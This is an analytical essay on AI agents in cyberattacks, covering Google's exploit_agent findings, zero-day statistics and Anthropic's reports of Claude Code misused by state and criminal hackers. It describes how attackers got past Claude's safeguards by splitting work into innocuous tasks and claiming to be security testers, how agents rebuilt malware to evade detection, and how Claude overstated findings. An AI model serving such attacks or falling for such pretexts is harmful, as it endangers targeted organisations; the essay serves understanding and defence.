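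Otto described the operation as the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish, with no human in the loop at any stage. He also quotes Google's narrower claim, which covers "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Of the seven stages of an attack, exploit_agent automated preparing the exploit, delivering it and breaking in. The published accounts do not establish that AI also ran the password-guessing and web-shell scripts, or chose which data to steal. Somebody had to set up the system and supply access to the models. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* in The Hill, reports that GTIG rated the threat as "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved. The two descriptions are compatible if "no human in the loop" means that nobody had to approve the individual steps.

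Comments in the code were in Russian, including one in a configuration file that told the user where to enter the AI service keys. Information on the server suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state. The comments suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the system, but Russian speakers live in many countries, and the person who wrote the instructions may not have carried out the attacks. An interest in French media also doesn't clearly indicate a criminal or a political motive. The case is therefore evidence of what an attacker can do with AI, but only weak evidence about Russian state hackers.

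### Why n-days suit automation

To find a zero-day, a hacker has to search a whole program for a mistake that may not be there. A security fix narrows the search because the flaw is usually in the lines that changed. If a program has 500,000 lines of code and a fix alters 40, an LLM can read those 40 lines and the code around them in a single prompt. The maker's announcement often explains the kind of flaw, and somebody may have published a sample exploit. The hacker can also install the old version of the program and test each attempt until one works, without alerting a victim.

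Vanderlee gave much the same explanation in September. She said it was possible that attackers found it "more accessible or efficient" to have LLMs compare versions and fixes than to look for new zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

Speed matters a great deal with n-days because each one loses value as people install the fix. If a company takes ten days to install a fix and hackers need seven days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for three days. If AI cuts the hackers' work to one day, they have nine days to get in, three times as long, without having learned any new technique.

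A case in the November report suggests that one day is realistic. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Security researchers used LLMs to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after the disclosure, a separate campaign, probably also using LLMs, attacked hundreds of organisations.

### Other agent frameworks

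Google found several other groups using or building agent frameworks, mostly to automate part of an attack. The table lists them alongside exploit_agent and the September theft.

| System | Who used it | What AI did | Outcome that Google reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike and Strix | Suspected Chinese group | Scanned two Asian companies and checked for flaws | No break-in |
| Coding chatbot with agents | Criminals, named as TeamPCP by SecurityWeek | Built and ran a mass credential theft | Thousands of credentials stolen |
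| exploit_agent | Unknown, probably Russian-speaking | Turned fixes into exploits and launched them | Stolen data on the server, number of victims not disclosed |
| CAIRN | Not named | Automated parts of an intrusion in the US aerospace sector | An intrusion, with no losses described |
| Modified PentAGI | Not named | Scanned organisations across Asia for flaws | Scanning only |
| Unnamed framework | China-linked group | Still under development, probably for espionage | None |

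Hexstrike, Strix, CAIRN and PentAGI are existing security-testing tools that let an LLM do some of the work. A group that uses them does not have to develop its own agents, which may help explain why so many appeared within a few months. The operator of the modified PentAGI kept it scanning from late August to early October. Google did not attribute the CAIRN intrusion to a state, although the target, an aerospace company, is a plausible one for spies. As of November, the documented activity of confirmed state hackers was still scanning targets and building tools.

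Attackers need access to powerful models to run such systems, and some steal that access. Matthews reports that criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts to run AI at the companies' expense, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. In the worst cases, total charges reached $1 million.

Google found that the frameworks left many traces when they ran without restrictions, as ARTEX had in Tracebit's tests. These traces make the frameworks easier to detect for now, but they help less against exploit_agent, which could finish attacking a website before anyone checked the logs. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect as they improve.

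Information operations also changed in scale. In May, GTIG wrote that none of the attempts it had seen gave these campaigns "breakthrough capabilities", although the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload had probably cloned real journalists' voices for its fake videos. In November, it described a commercial contractor that was using Gemini to help build a system for running more than 100,000 social media accounts from banks of remotely controlled phones. That figure is the system's design capacity and does not measure how many real people the accounts would reach. A separate platform had its image generator add camera flaws so that photographs of invented people would look like phone snapshots.

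### Zero-day counts and broken exploits

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, Otto reported, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That average is consistent with the 90 that Charrier and colleagues counted for that whole year. Even 2023, the record year, had only 100, so August was far outside the normal range.

The count does not show that AI caused the rise. It covers zero-days that attackers were caught using, whether or not the attackers had found them with AI. A single month can be unusual, and one campaign can add more than one flaw to the total. The PaperCut campaign, for example, added two. Defenders were also using AI, which may have helped them notice attacks they would have missed in earlier years.

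Software makers and researchers were also reporting many more flaws. According to Greig, disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The exploited flaws amounted to well under 1% of the number disclosed. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. GTIG attributed the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

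The monthly counts do not fit that explanation well. About 11 zero-days a month for seven months, plus 22 in August, makes roughly 99, or 70% of the 141 exploited flaws. In 2025, zero-days were 90 of 127, or 71%. If Google counted the same way each time, zero-days increased about as fast as the total, and faster attacks on n-days cannot explain the whole rise.

Many AI-generated exploits do not work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated. A count of published exploits would greatly overstate the danger. But failed attempts take an attacker little effort when a machine writes and tests the code, and one working exploit is enough to attack every website that still has the flaw.

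### "Much greater speed and scale"

Hultquist's comment on the November report was calmer than Google's announcement of a new era. He said that, for the most part, attackers were not using "new groundbreaking methods" to break in. Matthews quotes him as saying they were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". This describes exploit_agent well, and "for the most part" allows for exceptions such as the AI-built zero-day in May. His emphasis had shifted since May, when he said "It's here" in response to criminals who had apparently used AI to find an unknown flaw. In November he was talking mainly about flaws that everybody could have fixed.

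Hultquist kept one part of his earlier view, that AI helped hackers do work they already did. He named gains in speed and scale, which GTIG had called productivity gains in January 2025. He also still discussed only what attackers were actually doing, as he had asked others to do in 2023.

Hultquist no longer treated the large effects of AI as forecasts. In July 2025 he had warned that AI could soon automate an intrusion from the break-in to the ransomware. By November 2026 Google had a case in which AI automated the break-in, although it did not report that exploit_agent had deployed ransomware. He had also stopped treating faster attacks as something human defenders could handle by working harder. They would have to "embrace agentic defense", he said, or risk falling behind.

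Google stood to benefit from this advice because it sells AI security products and promoted one in the same statement. The advice still follows from how n-day attacks work. If hackers need only one day to write an exploit, a company that installs fixes after two days instead of ten is exposed for one day instead of nine, whether it uses AI agents or a better-staffed IT department.

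## More alarmed and more sceptical assessments

The sharpest dispute about AI and state hacking has been over Anthropic's model Claude rather than Gemini. On 13 November 2025, eight days after GTIG described malware that queries an LLM, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and reports that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

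### The Claude espionage campaign

The hackers had built a framework that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign.

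Anthropic based its 80 to 90% figure on the pace and pattern of the activity. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's public summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which was hundreds of times too high, and the company corrected it the next day. No person could work at the actual pace, but ordinary scanning software can, so the pace does not show how much Claude contributed and how much its tools did.

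The report also gives two timed examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Human work therefore made up about 3 to 5% of the total time.

None of these figures includes the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, called this the hardest part and said that people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The human share of the work depends heavily on how often hackers can reuse the framework. Suppose a framework takes 300 hours to build, and each target then takes ten hours of Claude's time and half an hour of a person's. People would have done about half of the work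 after 30 targets and 13% after 300. For a group that downloads a finished framework, the human share would start at about 5%.

Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" and that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

### What outsiders could not check

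Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained the day after publication that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. It included no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that an organisation can use to check whether the same hackers have been in its network. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This helped the recipients, but other researchers still could not test Anthropic's account.

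Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Anthropic had not published the prompts, code samples or failures that would have helped to answer her.

Some of the best evidence for sceptics came from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings", claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew attention to these errors and argued that a few successes among dozens of attempts did not show a dangerous new capability. The errors limit automation because somebody has to check the results, but they do not undermine the successful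 break-ins, which Anthropic says its own investigation validated. The low success rate is weaker evidence, since a spy service might accept 25 failures if each took only a few minutes of human attention. But Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders could not judge how valuable the successes were.

The attribution to China was also hard to check. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and hackers who worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not disclose. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and that independent agencies had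 not confirmed it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. GTIG had also expected attackers to avoid mainstream public models for such work. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives.

### Whether it was new

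Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the hackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Anthropic agreed with much of this, writing that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and that their own development work focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".

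Beaumont and Anthropic therefore disagreed mainly about whether doing familiar things with far fewer people counts as a fundamental change, and less about the tools themselves. In the terms GTIG used in January 2025, the change was a productivity gain, though a very large one if Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is right. Calling it "just" automation would understate how much a small group could now attempt. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from a policy institute, took a sensible middle position, saying that the operation's impact was unknown but that it appeared to be the first public example of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

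Tentler's doubt about the facts has held up less well than Beaumont's complaint about novelty, because by November 2026 several organisations had reported agents that carried out multi-step attacks. But both men were commenting on one campaign in November 2025, so their remarks may not reflect their views of later attacks.

Hultquist told The Record in February 2026 that Chinese groups were developing a variety of agentic uses, but he was discussing Gemini. His comment is consistent with the Claude campaign but is not an endorsement of Anthropic's figures. CyberScoop's account of the dispute does not mention him.

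### People who were more alarmed

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in December 2025 that the campaign threatened defence in depth, in which organisations stack several layers of protection so that an intruder who gets past one will probably fail at the next. According to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he considered the breakdown of this strategy a deeper danger than new tools.

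Attackers could defeat layered defences by making enough attempts. If a company has three layers and each stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A human team that makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of success, but a machine that makes 2,000 has about an 86% chance. These figures assume that each attempt is independent and that nobody reacts to the failures. Agents are noisy, however, and a company that notices the first hundred attempts can block the rest, which partly answers Lohn's argument. Lohn and Hultquist could both accept that attackers were using old methods faster, but Lohn drew a more drastic conclusion for defenders.

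Others disagreed with Hultquist mainly about timing. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, written after a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025, warned that even unsophisticated states and criminals would soon be able to launch autonomous operations. The Council on Foreign Relations called the campaign "the dawn of a new era for AI agents in cyberattacks", but noted that people had supervised the agents. Hultquist first said in May 2026 that an era of AI-driven exploitation had arrived.

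Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months, and that the Claude campaign had just shortened this timeline. Google's first case of an automated break-in, exploit_agent, came a year later, and GTIG still thought at least one person was involved. The original forecast looks more accurate than the shortened one, at least on Google's evidence.

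Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) expressed more concern about undetected attacks. Anthropic had caught the campaign only because the hackers used a service it monitors. Google's evidence has the same gap.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic became more alarmed over the next ten months. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says that the Chinese group's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

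| Who | What AI did | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software, over 300,000 identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, including two undergraduates | Searched for flaws around the clock, wrote and tested exploits | Student data, citizens' records, access to a retailer's systems |
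| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Found credentials, explored victims' systems, extracted data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, among other thefts |
| One French-speaking activist | Helped write an exploit, managed groups of agents | About 140,000 records, some including political opinions |

The report also listed indicators of compromise for several groups, which addresses Beaumont's main complaint about the earlier report. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic on how much of the work Claude did. The company says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they show what some attackers have managed but not how common such attacks are. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

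The Russian case differs most from Google's reports, in which confirmed state hackers mainly scanned targets and built agent tools. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers from Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. The AI ran some commands inside victims' networks under the hackers' direction. The hackers also stole mail from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days taking apart a drone's vision system. These are substantial results for a spy service, even though mail theft and phishing are old techniques.

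GTIG said in September that it had not seen a fully autonomous system find zero-days and use them against real targets. The Changsha group came close to this. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and another tried to break into the same kinds of equipment belonging to government organisations. But Anthropic described the research and the attacks as separate workflows and did not tie the new flaws to a particular break-in.

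### Who gains most

Hultquist had argued that smaller criminal groups would gain more from AI than spies, because speed helps extortionists and noise exposes anyone who wants to stay hidden. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, accepted the point about noise but grouped attackers by how much stealth they need. He thought that speed and scale would suit states that care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden, and that Western governments would probably stick to slower methods. On this view, a Chinese spy service may have more in common with a ransomware gang than with a Western agency.

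Anthropic's accounts of criminal hacking support Hultquist's claim about speed. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, criminals went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The Russian case is harder to fit into his argument, because the group used AI to become less visible. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then changed and rebuilt the code until the products no longer detected it. An agent can do this on the hackers' own computers without alerting the victim. Anthropic argued that, at least in theory, attackers could now evade new detections faster than defenders could develop them. The need for stealth can therefore be a reason to use AI as well as a reason to hold back,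 though one group's behaviour does not refute a claim about averages.

Small groups also gained skill. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. Anthropic compared such activists to advanced persistent threats, which overstates the similarity because a spy service also has analysts, long-term targets and protection from arrest. But the case supports SecurityWeek's September headline, which warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources "nation-state-level reach".

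### Reports from other companies and governments

On 24 November 2026, Palo Alto Networks, a security company that competes with Google, published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. In it, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of computer system. The agents used standard tools, which fits Hultquist's comment on Google's November report, and left distinctive traces, which fits his earlier point about noise.

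Two days later Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported five confirmed attacks by AI agents, the first in the country, four of which had succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and that two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. The victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that blocked an attack may never have noticed that an agent was behind it, so four out of five is not a reliable measure of the agents' success rate. The centre also did not know who the attackers were, so the cases are not evidence about state hackers in particular.

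The Swiss agency said agents often scan for known flaws that organisations have not fixed, run many attacks in parallel and switch methods when defences respond. It also found that the number of freely available AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, though this figure does not measure attacks. Italy's incident response team had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. The centre blamed old weaknesses, such as missing login checks and passwords left in published code, but said the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks were new.

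These accounts support Hultquist's description of known weaknesses and greater speed. They also give some support to both sides of the argument about what defenders should do. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), Hutchins, who had dismissed PROMPTFLUX, thought that most organisations just needed better basic defences. The post itself, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reproduced part of Anthropic's summary without comment. The British list of weaknesses supports Hutchins's view, since it includes passwords left in code, which an agent could not use if developers had kept them out.

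But basic work takes people time. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that experts agreed AI multiplied what one moderately trained attacker could do, while defenders had nothing comparable yet. Hultquist's advice to adopt agentic defence addresses that imbalance.

### Who profits from alarm

Google sells the kind of defence that Hultquist recommends. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on the same day as the exploit_agent findings, paired the news of autonomous attacks with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. Google had made a similar case to Congress in December 2025, when its witness, Royal Hansen, said that defenders "have to use AI in defense" and described the company's tools for finding and fixing flaws, according to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals.

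Google's earlier reports suggest that it does not simply exaggerate the threat. Mandiant was already selling security services in August 2023, when it reported that hackers' use of AI was limited. In January 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found only productivity gains. By May 2026 GTIG was writing about "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google had a reason to exaggerate throughout this period, so that reason alone does not explain the timing of the change.

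The January 2025 report is weaker evidence of restraint than the 2023 survey, which did not assess Google's own model. The report covered misuse of Gemini, and Google also gains when its chatbot looks safe.

Critics also suspected Anthropic of self-interest. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called its 2025 report "a marketing stunt", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator who was alarmed by it that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. LeCun had an interest too, since regulation could have affected Meta's models. Anthropic's report did advertise what Claude could do and recommend AI for defence, but it also disclosed that hackers had got past Claude's safeguards and that the model had produced false information, which an advertisement would be likely to leave out.

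The government agencies are a better check on Google and Anthropic because they do not sell AI models or security products. Their reports support Google's claim that AI agents are now breaking into real systems, but they do not verify its account of exploit_agent or Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude did. Google's commercial interest shows more in its announcement of a new era than in Hultquist's calmer comment on the same findings.
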